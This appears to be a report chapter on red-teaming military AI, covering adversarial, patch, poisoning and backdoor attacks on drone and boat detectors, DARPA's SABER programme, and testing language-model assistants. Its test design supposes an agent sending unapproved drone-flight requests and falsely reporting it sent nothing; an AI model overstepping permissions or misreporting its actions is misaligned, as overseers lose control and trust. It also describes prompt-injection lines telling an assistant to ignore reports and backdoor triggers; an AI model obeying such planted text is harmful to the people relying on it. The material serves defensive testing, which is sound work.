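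The likelihoods that adaptive stress testing assigns to failures can help rank them but don't show how often they would occur. Lee and colleagues give a value of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision. This is a probability density for one exact sequence of manoeuvres, not the chance of a collision.

Testers can recover a rate by importance weighting. They deliberately run too many trials in the dangerous conditions and then give each result a weight:

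weight = share of those conditions in service ÷ share of those conditions in the test

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failures, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose the drone meets low sun over fresh snow on one flight in 1,000. The testers simulate 1,000 flights and put half of them in that condition. They record 200 failures, all in the snow. The raw failure rate is 20 per cent, but the condition makes up 0.001 of flights in service and 0.5 of the test, so each failure has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The weights add up to 0.4. Dividing that by the 1,000 simulated flights gives an estimated failure rate in service of 0.0004, or one flight in 2,500.

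A simpler calculation confirms this. The detector failed on 200 of the 500 snow flights, or 40 per cent. Such flights normally make up one in 1,000, so the probability of a snow failure on any given flight is 0.0004. If the testers had simulated 1,000 flights in their normal proportions, they would have met the condition about once and would probably have seen no failures.

The testers have measured the risk from snow much more precisely than the risk from other conditions. Allowing for chance in the 500 snow flights, snow probably contributes between 0.00036 and 0.00044 to the overall failure rate. By the rule of three, the 500 ordinary flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent in those conditions, which is 15 times the whole estimate. Each ordinary flight has a weight of almost 2, so a single failure among them would have raised the estimate from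 0.0004 to about 0.0024. The testers would need about 7,500 ordinary flights without a failure to bring the upper limit for those conditions down to 0.0004.

The estimated failure rate also depends on how often the condition occurs in real use. If the drone goes to a northern brigade that meets low sun over snow on one flight in 200, the failure rate from snow is five times higher, at 0.002. With several parameters, the testers have to know how often each combination occurs, and weather records seldom cover parameters such as the spacing of enemy lorries. The weights can also become so uneven that one unusual failure accounts for most of the estimate. The test report should give the largest weights so readers can see when this has happened.

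The runs from the search are usually unsuitable for this calculation, because the program picked each scenario based on earlier results, and the probability of its picking any particular one is often unknown. It is safer to use the search to find the dangerous regions, then fix a sampling plan that covers both those regions and ordinary conditions, and make fresh runs. Even then, the rate does not hold against an enemy who can choose the conditions.

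### When the simulator is wrong

In Go, the simulation and the real game are identical, but for nearly everything else the simulator is an approximation. A search can therefore find failures that would never happen in reality and miss real ones that the simulator cannot produce.

The work on ACAS X gives examples of both. Some near-collisions occurred because a pilot who was flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Real pilots receive an earlier alert about nearby traffic, which makes such blunders less likely. The simulator didn't include the effect of those alerts, so Lee and colleagues concluded that these failures were even rarer than their model implied. Their simulator also had perfect sensors, and its pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay of three or five seconds. It therefore could not reveal near-collisions caused by a faulty altitude reading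 or by a pilot who ignored an instruction. Similarly, the first RAPT simulator contained no navigation errors, so it could not show that the vehicle's software failed to allow for them.

According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, the tools for automated adversarial testing all assume that testers have an accredited simulator, meaning one that an official has approved for a particular use. Testers should check what that use was, because an official may have approved the simulator for estimating average performance after comparing it with a few dozen ordinary flights, while a search will try odd combinations of conditions that nobody has checked. The search also tends to concentrate on errors in the simulator. Suppose the drone's simulator draws shadows slightly apart from the lorries when the sun is very low, and this confuses the detector. The scores fall, the program concentrates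 on low sun, and the team ends up with hundreds of failures caused by a drawing error.

The team can catch many false failures before flight testing. It can change the simulator settings it trusts least, such as haze or camera noise, and see whether the failure persists. A failure that disappears when the haze changes by 2 per cent may be an artefact of the simulator, but the model may really be brittle, so the team shouldn't discard the failure on that basis alone. Repeating the test in a different developer's simulator is a stronger check, because that simulator is less likely to contain the same error.

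Live trials are the best check, and they should include scenarios that the detector passed in simulation as well as those it failed. Teams tend to fly only the failures, which tells them nothing about what the simulator is hiding. Suppose the drone's team flies 20 of the simulated failures and 20 passes, chosen at random from each set:

| Result in simulation | Flown live | Failed live | Passed live |
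|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Passed | 20 | 3 | 17 |

Six of the 20 simulated failures did not recur in flight, so perhaps 30 per cent of the search's findings are false. Three of the simulated passes failed in flight, which is more serious. With only 20 flights, the true share of such hidden failures could be from about 3 to 38 per cent. The team should find out what the three had in common. If all of them involved dust on the lens, the simulator probably doesn't model dust properly.

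The team can also recreate failures from earlier live flights in the simulator. If the detector missed a convoy in real drizzle but finds it every time in simulated drizzle, the team cannot trust any search in that simulator to find failures in rain. The team should then correct the simulator, or test the detector in rain on live flights and report that the search did not cover rain.

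## Testing against deliberate attack

A search in simulation can find conditions in which the drone's detector fails. An enemy can create such conditions or tamper with the detector. The red team tests for this by playing each opponent in its threat models.

A guideline on AI risks, the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), divides attacks on models into evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which someone questions a model in order to copy it or recover its training data. Backdoors are a special case of poisoning, but they need a different test. (Attacks through the text that a language model reads also need their own tests.)

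| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it achieves | How testers emulate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control of something the sensor sees, or of the video feed | A wrong answer for as long as the trick lasts | Alter stored images, then paint, print or cover real objects |
| Poisoning | A way to get altered images or labels into the training data | Worse performance, either generally or on one type of target | Train a separate copy on altered data and compare it with the original |
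| Backdoor | The same, and later a chance to show the trigger | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears | Plant a known trigger in a separate copy and see whether anyone notices |
| Extraction | Many answers from the model, or captured equipment | A substitute model, or clues about the training data | Let some testers see only the outputs, with a limit on queries |

### The mathematics of evasion

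Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values from 0 to 1, and y the right answer for it. Let f be the model and L its loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers often define the size as the largest change to any single value. With ε = 0.01, each value can then move by two or three of the 255 brightness steps, which people rarely notice.

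The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, while the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss. Both use the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter or pixel value.

A toy detector shows why tiny changes to an image can have a large effect. It multiplies each of 100,000 pixel values by either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and reports a vehicle if the total is above zero. For one image, the total is 0.6. The attacker lowers every value with a positive multiplier by 0.01 and raises every value with a negative one by 0.01. Each change takes 0.00001 off the total, but together they take off 1, so the total falls to −0.4 and the detector no longer reports a vehicle. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.003. Real networks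 are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way. A detector can therefore pass a test with random camera noise and still be easy to attack.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the search for δ is rarely exhaustive, so an attack may fail only because the search was poor. Testers should report the limit ε, the search method and the share of images on which the attack worked.

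Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, tried such attacks on the software of an experimental uncrewed boat belonging to the University of Plymouth and the Royal Navy. If the boat loses its link to the operator, a vision model takes over and stops it when an object appears ahead. The researchers altered a camera image to cut the model's confidence that a vessel was present from 0.82 to below 0.3, where the model stops reporting it. Changing a single pixel, which had worked on low-resolution images in earlier research, was less effective on the boat's sharper images, and changing 50 pixels had limited success.

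Walter and colleagues judged such attacks unlikely in practice. The attacker would have to alter a live feed of 60 frames a second, and anyone with that much access could probably take over the boat's computer by simpler means. Altering pixels is an easy way for the drone's team to measure brittleness, but it is of little help in predicting what a column commander would do.

Developers can harden a model through adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The National Academies found that performance on ordinary inputs often falls as robustness improves, and that defences built against known attacks don't work against new ones. The team should therefore rerun the ordinary tests on a hardened model and, as with any retrained model, search for new attacks.

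### From altered pixels to painted vehicles

In a physical attack, the enemy changes the scene and leaves the video feed alone. The usual tool is a patch, a printed or painted pattern that covers part of an object. It can be as bold as the enemy likes, but it has to work in many pictures, because the enemy doesn't control the camera. The problem becomes:

maximise the average, over many conditions t, of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y)

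Here p is the pattern, and A places it in the image x under conditions t, such as its position, rotation and apparent size. A pattern that works only from one exact viewpoint scores badly on this average.

A drone's camera captures less detail from higher up. If one pixel covers 4 centimetres of ground from 100 metres, a two-metre panel on a lorry's roof is 50 pixels wide. From 400 metres it is only 12 or 13 pixels wide, and its finer markings blur together. A flat panel also looks half as wide when seen 60 degrees from straight on. A printer may not be able to reproduce the panel's intended colours, and sunlight and shadow change how they look.

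Walter and colleagues saw several of these effects at sea, using printed panels that they had secretly trained the boat's model to misread. Larger and brighter panels worked from further away than small or camouflage-coloured ones. The position of the sun made a large difference, and salt or water on the camera housing weakened both the attack and the model's normal detection. They report these as observations, without success rates.

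Two well-known experiments measured how often an attack succeeded. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The classifier misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames from a moving car. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed a shirt to hide its wearer from a person detector. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time in digital tests and 57 per cent when worn.

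Neither rate applies to lorries seen from the air. Du, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a more similar case in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They placed printed patterns on or beside cars, which substantially weakened a detector viewing the cars from above. But the results depend on the cameras, heights and detector used, so the drone's team still has to fly its own trials.

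A per-frame miss rate can also make an attack look more useful than it is, because an analyst may need only one detection to start looking. If the detector missed a person in 57 per cent of frames and the frames were independent, that person would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten frames in a row (0.57¹⁰). The real chance is higher because neighbouring frames look alike. The team should record how long a vehicle stays hidden on a whole pass, as well as the share of frames in which the detector misses it.

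A second sensor can make it harder for an enemy to hide a vehicle, since paint that confuses a camera may not hide a hot engine from a thermal sensor. If the system reports a vehicle when either sensor detects it, the enemy must fool both, but if both sensors must agree, fooling one is enough. The enemy might also jam or blind one sensor to make the system rely on the other. The team should therefore test the sensors separately, together and with each one disabled.

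### Concealment without calculation

People can sometimes defeat a detector without any mathematics. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts the best-known case, a story told by Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a robot's detector on a group of US Marines, then challenged eight Marines to touch the robot without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

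This account is one official's recollection of an early system, with no published data, so it can't show how often other detectors would fail. The detector probably failed because its training data showed people walking and included no somersaults or moving boxes, both of which a human sentry would have noticed.

The drone's team can copy the exercise for very little money. It can give a platoon an afternoon to hide vehicles with tarpaulins, branches and scrap timber, and offer a prize for the one that stays hidden longest. The soldiers shouldn't know how the detector works, because the column commander in the threat model doesn't know either. Human analysts should watch the same video, so that the team can distinguish tricks that exploit a weakness in the detector from good camouflage that also fools people.

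### Poisoning and backdoors

In the team's third threat model, a dishonest contractor tampers with the training data. Swapping labels at random would make the detector worse, but testers would probably notice the low score. A more careful contractor would alter only the pictures of one type of lorry, or plant a backdoor by adding the same small mark to some images and labelling them falsely. The detector would then learn to connect the mark with the false label and otherwise behave normally.

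Walter and colleagues did this to the boat's model, using a multicoloured flag as the trigger. The boat seemed to work properly until the flag came into view, even from far away. The model then stopped recognising the vessel carrying the flag, and the boat hit that vessel. For the more dangerous trials, the researchers used a smaller boat with the same software and kept manual control of the throttle.

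The trial shows that a backdoor can still work at sea, in real weather and through a real camera. It is weaker evidence of how easily an enemy could plant one, because the owners gave the researchers access and the system had no defences against such attacks.

An attacker may need to alter only a little of the training data. Walter and colleagues cite research in which attackers changed less than 0.1 per cent of it, though they also cite a warning that a percentage alone can mislead because the size of the data set also matters. Walter and colleagues trained a second model to detect poisoned images. It found 71 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned.

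If the contractor had altered 200 of the drone's 100,000 training images, screening that caught 71 per cent of them would find 142 and leave 58. Those 58 would be about 0.06 per cent of the total, which might still be enough for the attack to work. If poisoned images were rarer than in the researchers' test, a larger share of the screening's alarms would also be false. But an analyst who saw the same odd mark in 142 images could search for it in the rest.

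Screening requires access to the training images. A programme that buys a finished model could retrain it on clean images, but Walter and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived this. Other methods look for signs of a backdoor in a model's parameters. These are worth running, but finding no signs doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

### Testing the monitor instead of every trigger

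The National Academies call it intractable to test a model against every possible trigger. For example, a square of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, can form 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 40 million billion years, even without varying colour, size or position. A real search could be much shorter, because a trigger usually still works when slightly altered. But a trigger can also be the rotation of an ordinary object or a combination of ordinary objects, and no tester could list all of those.

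The National Academies recommend making backdoors hard to plant and adding a monitor that checks the model while it is running. Testers simulate a backdoor that makes the model fail, then check that the monitor detects the failure.

For the drone, the team would train a separate copy of the detector to ignore any lorry with an orange panel on its roof. It would load this copy onto one drone, fly over lorries with and without the panel, and record whether the monitor or the analyst detected the fault, and how quickly. The team would choose the trigger without telling the people who run the monitor. Because the altered copy could create the danger the test is meant to address, the team would also have to store it securely and delete it afterwards.

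The National Academies propose monitoring for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance. A monitor that compares the drone's outputs with preset limits would flag a detector that suddenly marked 500 vehicles in a field, but not one that missed a single lorry, because an empty road is a normal output. To catch the missed lorry, the monitor needs a separate source of information, such as a thermal camera or a second detector trained on images that the contractor never handled.

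### Copying the model or its data

The enemy laboratory in the team's second threat model wants a copy of the detector to practise against. It may be able to copy the model from a crashed drone. Otherwise, it could submit many images, record the answers and train a substitute that behaves similarly. A substitute is useful because attacks often transfer, meaning that a pattern designed to fool one model also fools another.

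Other extraction attacks recover training images or reveal whether a particular image was among them. An enemy could use them to learn which of its vehicles the drone's owners have photographed. The National Academies add that a model hardened by adversarial training may reveal which attacks its developers prepared for.

Walter and colleagues decided not to run these attacks on the boat because its training images weren't sensitive, its model was easy to recreate, and nobody could submit thousands of queries to a boat at sea. The drone differs because the enemy may capture one. The team could give two members a drone and a fixed number of queries and ask them to build a substitute for its detector. The most useful result is the number of attacks designed on the substitute that also work on the real detector.

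### Ordinary intrusion

All of these attacks are easier for someone who has already broken into the system. The National Academies consider such a break-in the most important risk, and note that ordinary threats, such as software flaws, insiders and weak networks, are often more serious than the new ones.

When testing the Plymouth boat, Walter and colleagues found known flaws in common software for developing machine learning models before they attempted anything sophisticated. An update would fix most of these flaws. They also found that the boat's vision system did not check its input images, depended on a single camera, and was missing from the marine station's software inventory.

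The National Academies recommend that the Air Force extend "zero trust" to all its AI systems. Under this approach, every user, device and program must keep proving its identity and its right to access data. The committee expects this to protect much or even all of what attackers could exploit. That seems too optimistic for a drone, because a network can confirm that a picture came from the right camera but not that an apparent haystack in it isn't a disguised lorry. In the same chapter, the committee accepts that an enemy can still use camouflage and deception against a system with strong cyber defences.

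### From GARD to SABER

DARPA has funded work on both defence and attack. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to find defences against broad classes of attack. In December 2021 the programme released public tools, including Armory, a platform for running repeatable tests of attacks and defences, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real places. GARD gave testers better tools but didn't solve the problem. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied attacks on image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress on robustness. They advise red teams to report such a weakness as a permanent class of problem, and each working attack as a separate instance, because fixing one attack doesn't remove the underlying weakness.

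A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a red team that can attack complete systems in the field. The programme manager's briefing for bidders, which has the same title (Bastian, 2025), lists eight places to attack, including the scenery, the sensors, the training database and the finished model. The team may combine physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the model, as long as the effect is on the AI.

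SABER has two exercises, one with a driverless ground vehicle and one with a drone. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will work with several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. It must consider several sensors at once, and its effectiveness will also depend on how far it degrades the human supervisor's decisions. The programme excludes generative AI and the development of defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the systems' owners.

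Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as:

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled to a common range. The weights θ add up to one. The target is for R to rise by 40 per cent between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

R can rise even if the attack does no more damage. Suppose an attack slows the vehicle to 40 per cent of its normal speed (P = 0.4), with T = 0.5, C = 0.3 and equal weights. R is then 2.5. If the team halves the time and cost without slowing the vehicle any further, R rises by 50 per cent to 3.75, and the team beats its target. Cheaper attacks do matter, since more enemies can afford them, but a reader should ask for P separately.

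DARPA awarded at least some of the contracts in early 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February. The contract database HigherGov lists it as lasting two years. Another database, BidPulsar, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin, dated 1 February. The software company Kitware has a $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks.

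SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation, a nine-month exercise with ground vehicles, and then a similar exercise with drones. With a February 2026 start, the ground exercise would have begun in about June, the third of its four experiments would be due in November, and the drone exercise would follow in about March 2027. DARPA's public description of SABER gives no results that would show whether the program has kept to this timetable. Researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, and much of the work is secret, so outsiders may never see the most useful findings.

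### Do laboratory attacks matter on a battlefield?

Sceptics can cite the National Academies committee's conclusions that existing research mostly assumes unimpeded access to the model, that an enemy is unlikely to get this access through normal military protections, and that the standard image collections used in the research are inadequate for simulating real attacks. Battlefields also have dust, movement and more than one sensor, and an enemy who does gain access has easier ways to cause harm. DARPA's *SABER* page states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Sceptics can therefore argue that a red team that spends weeks computing patterns is neglecting simpler methods, such as stealing passwords or covering targets with tarpaulins.

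The same National Academies chapter also provides much of the opposing case. It warns that some attacks need no access to the model, and that an enemy may be able to develop the others on a similar model and transfer them to the target. Walter and colleagues consider a physical patch one of the most likely attacks on the boat, because someone could design it without inside knowledge and then put it in view. They applied their own patch only to digital images, so they didn't show that it works at sea. The lack of battlefield demonstrations is also weak reassurance because, as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) reports, nobody has a well-developed way to test deployed systems for these weaknesses.

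The two sides disagree less when they consider each attack separately. The sceptics are probably right about invisible changes to a live video feed. Their argument is weaker for concealment, which needs no access, and for tampering by someone who already handles the data. Printed patterns are the uncertain case, because the published rates come from other cameras and targets.

The drone's team should therefore start by finding out who can replace the model or alter its training images. It should spend its first flights on tarpaulins, netting and decoys, and then test the simulated backdoor. For printed patterns, the team can use its full access to the model to design the best pattern it can, put it on real lorries and fly the drone over them at several heights. If even that pattern fails at 100 metres, the enemy laboratory probably has little chance of succeeding at 400. If it works, the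 team should try again with a pattern designed on a substitute model, to find out whether an enemy without a captured drone could do the same.

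## Probing language models and AI agents in military use

Unlike the drone's detector, which takes one kind of input and does one job, a language model accepts any text and may be used for different jobs, such as summarising patrol reports and drafting supply plans. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, for example by searching a database, running code or sending messages.

The US military already uses language models on a large scale. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Google's Gemini was the first model on it. ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration.

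### An operating envelope without edges

Testers can list the heights at which a drone should work and then fly it outside that range, but they can't do the same for a language model's inputs, because users decide what to ask. A clerk who finds that the model fills in travel forms well may next ask it whether a bridge will carry a tank transporter, and nothing on the screen shows that this request is riskier.

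*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, and up to 94 per cent of questions about things that don't exist. Vendors have since replaced many models, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones, but they show how much reliability can depend on the model and the question.

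The red team therefore has to find out which tasks the model is unfit for, as well as how it fails at the tasks it was bought for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that owners closely restrict what a model may do, instead of listing what it may not, and use red-teaming to help set the limits. This is practical when users reach the model through a form with one purpose, but in an open chat window a list of permitted tasks works only if users follow it.

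The model also changes. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, so testing them once made more sense. The department now wants to use leading new models within 30 days of their release. A red team needs tasks it can rerun on each new version within days, along with new tasks that the vendor cannot have trained on. It also has to test each vendor's model separately.

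Manual 5000.101 gives these teams no binding procedure, because its December 2024 edition excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that Pentagon policy had not kept up with the models' uneven reliability. They added that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it. This suggests that teams still had no binding procedure at that time, though confirming it would require checking the manual's current edition. A team can still borrow from the manual, in which the Department of Defense asks testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks.

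### Writing the tasks

Suppose a brigade wants an assistant that answers questions about routes for supply convoys. (This example and its figures are invented.) It reads patrol reports, drone logs and engineers' records, and it can send requests for drone flights. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, advise stakeholders to state what they absolutely cannot allow a system to do, as well as what they want from it. The convoy commander lists four outcomes:

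- the assistant calls a route usable when the latest report says it is blocked;
- it presents old information as current;
- it sends a flight request that nobody approved;
- it reveals a convoy's timing to someone without permission to see it.

The team then writes tasks based on questions that staff have asked, keeping the abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing details. It also varies the users. A tired corporal might type six words, a staff officer might paste in four pages, and a third user might push for a particular answer, such as "Confirm the bridge is fine, we leave at six." Some tasks should use reports in an ally's language because, as Majumdar and colleagues note, most testing covers only English.

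Next, the team plants stale and false information. An engineer's report of 3 May says a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and a patrol report of 19 May says one span has cracked. The assistant should rely on the later report. In one variation, the team makes the older report look more official. In another, it removes the later report, and the assistant should warn that its only information dates from 3 May. The team also asks about a bridge that doesn't exist.

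The team must agree on scoring rules before the first run, including, for example, whether a correct answer with no date counts as a failure. Two people should score a sample of answers separately, without knowing which version of the model produced them. If they often disagree, the rules are too vague. Another language model can score thousands of answers for little money, but people need to check a sample of its scores because it may make the same mistakes as the model under test.

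Many models have guardrails, which are training or filters meant to stop unwanted answers. CSET suggests also testing a version without them to see how much difference they make. It also suggests counting how many characters or words a tester must change in a prompt to get past them. If that number falls from one version to the next, the guardrails may have become weaker.

### Testing tools and permissions

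A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it may not distinguish between them. An enemy can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. The red team can test for this by adding a line to the description of a captured map, telling the assistant to ignore other reports and call the northern road clear. It should try the same line in an email, a file name and a scanned image, because a filter may check only some of these.

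Hidden instructions can do more harm if the model can act. The team should list every tool and permission the assistant has, then write tasks that are harder or impossible to complete within those permissions. One task might need a record the user isn't allowed to open. Another might be much easier if the assistant sent a flight request without waiting for approval.

Testers should score these tasks from the system's logs, because the assistant may report that it sent nothing when it did send something. They should count blocked attempts separately from completed actions. If the assistant tries to send 20 unapproved requests and the software blocks them all, the permissions worked, but the model is still unsafe to connect to a system with weaker permissions. The team needs to run the tests on a sealed copy of the system with dummy accounts, because a test on the live system could launch a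 real drone.

Testing the language model alone would miss many of these failures. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service, where the connection can introduce weaknesses.

### Repeating each run

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question well on one attempt and dangerously on another. The red team has to repeat each task several times, each in a fresh session, with the settings that the brigade will use.

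Suppose the team runs the cracked-bridge task 50 times, and the assistant calls the bridge usable in three of them, an observed failure rate of 6 per cent. If that is the true rate, a team that ran the task once would have a 94 per cent chance of missing the failure, and a team that ran it five times would still have a 73 per cent chance (0.94⁵).

Three failures are too few to fix the rate precisely. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval has two limits:

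- At the lower limit, the chance of three or more failures in 50 runs is 2.5 per cent. This gives a rate of about 1.3 per cent.
- At the upper limit, the chance of three or fewer failures in 50 runs is 2.5 per cent. This gives a rate of about 16.5 per cent.

If the brigade asks 20 questions like this a day, it could get a dangerous answer anywhere from once every four days to more than three times a day. The team can already say that the failure is real and not extremely rare. That may be enough for a decision, and if it isn't, more runs will narrow that range.

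The vendor then changes the assistant's instructions, and the next 50 runs produce no failures. This is limited evidence that the change worked, because if it had made no difference and three failures had fallen at random among the 100 runs, there would still be a 12 per cent chance that all three were in the first 50. The team would need about 300 runs without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the new failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

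Repeating one task also doesn't show how the system performs on other tasks. If the 50 runs had been five runs each of ten wordings, all three failures might have come from the same wording. The interval above would then be misleading, and the team should run that wording many more times. A sensible plan is to run many different tasks a few times each, then repeat the ones that produced a bad or borderline answer.

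The results might support advice like this:

| Task | Runs | Unacceptable answers | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise one patrol report | 300 | 0 | Fit for use |
| Combine reports about a route | 50 | 3 | Use only if someone opens the latest report |
| Calculate fuel for a convoy | 50 | 11 | Unfit; use the existing calculator |
| Judge whether a village is empty | 50 | 29 | Unfit |

### The military medicine exercise

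DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) describes an exercise in which more than 200 volunteers tested three well-known language models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office ran it with Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit. The volunteers included clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They wrote realistic requests about fictional patients to test the models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias.

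The participants reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to patients' demographics. The department gave few other details about the findings. It planned to turn the results into benchmark data sets for judging future vendors and tools, and to write a playbook for other parts of the department. An earlier exercise in spring 2024 had offered a financial bounty, according to the official announcement reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

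The exercise benefited from using clinicians, who can spot a plausible but dangerous dose that a software tester would miss, and from testing specific tasks rather than a model's general safety. But without the number of requests, the number of duplicates and the severity of each finding, an outsider cannot tell from the 800 findings whether the models failed often or which one was best. The participants were volunteers acting as ordinary users, so the exercise is weak evidence about deliberate attack. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the method is more useful now than the results.

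There is less public evidence on language models in military planning, intelligence and targeting. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, urges the department to replace vendor-led or improvised tests with its own mission-specific ones, and to measure how people and AI perform together. The closest field evidence concerns an older system, an early form of Maven that was not a language model. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that this early military AI reduced civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia. Reported harm rose after its introduction, but that alone doesn't show that the AI was the cause.

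### Testing the people who use the answers

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it, so the red team has to test the whole workflow. Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models' fluent writing, precise coordinates and ranked targets encourage users to trust them too much. Researchers call this tendency to defer to machines "automation bias." Majumdar and colleagues recommend looking for it at the design stage by asking how users might rely too heavily on a system or work around its limits.

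The brigade's team could give 30 staff officers a set of draft answers from the assistant, some with planted errors, and record how many errors the officers catch. If the assistant is wrong 6 per cent of the time and the officers catch half of its errors, 3 per cent of all answers are wrong and still reach the commander. If the officers have two minutes per answer instead of ten and catch only a fifth of the errors, that figure rises to 4.8 per cent, although the model's score is the same.

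A second group should answer the same questions without the assistant. If those officers are wrong 8 per cent of the time, the assistant helps even when users are careless. The team should also count how often officers reject correct answers, because users who distrust the assistant will work around it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture and proposed which unit should strike a target and how.

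The official findings were still secret on 26 November 2026. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that a preliminary military inquiry found US forces probably responsible and traced the error to outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classed the building as a military target because it was once part of a neighbouring naval base, but it had been separate from the base since at least 2016. According to a report carried by the television station KEYT, investigators gave their findings to US Central Command in April, and an official said the failures went back years.

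An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. It remains unclear whether anyone ordered an optional check of the intelligence before the strike. Three sources told CNN that there had been repeated warnings to verify the outdated intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

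Accounts conflict about AI's role. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts and old target lists. He argued that AI would probably have caught the error, since even a simple internet search could have revealed the school. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review who listed several causes, including over-reliance on AI, flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article, relays Bloomberg's report under a headline that goes further than the officials did. Former officials cited by O'Connor say that across the war as a whole, the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed, but the people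 behind them may be unable to keep up.

Nobody has publicly established that a language model played any part in this strike. Maven included Anthropic's model Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but Albergotti writes that Claude scanned and summarised documents. Neither account shows that Claude handled the record for the school.

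A red team can base a test on the case without settling who was to blame. It can plant an outdated record in a copy of the target database, put the correction in a separate tool, and see whether any person or system in the workflow catches the error before approval. It should run the test at the pace of a real campaign, because reviewers with a thousand targets a day have little time for each. It can also try the remedy Albergotti's argument implies, an automatic check against public maps and business listings, and count both the errors caught and the false alarms.

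Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing tasks. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters most. The team should therefore also test whether the unit would discover a mistaken strike and correct the record that led to it.

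### When the model recognises the test

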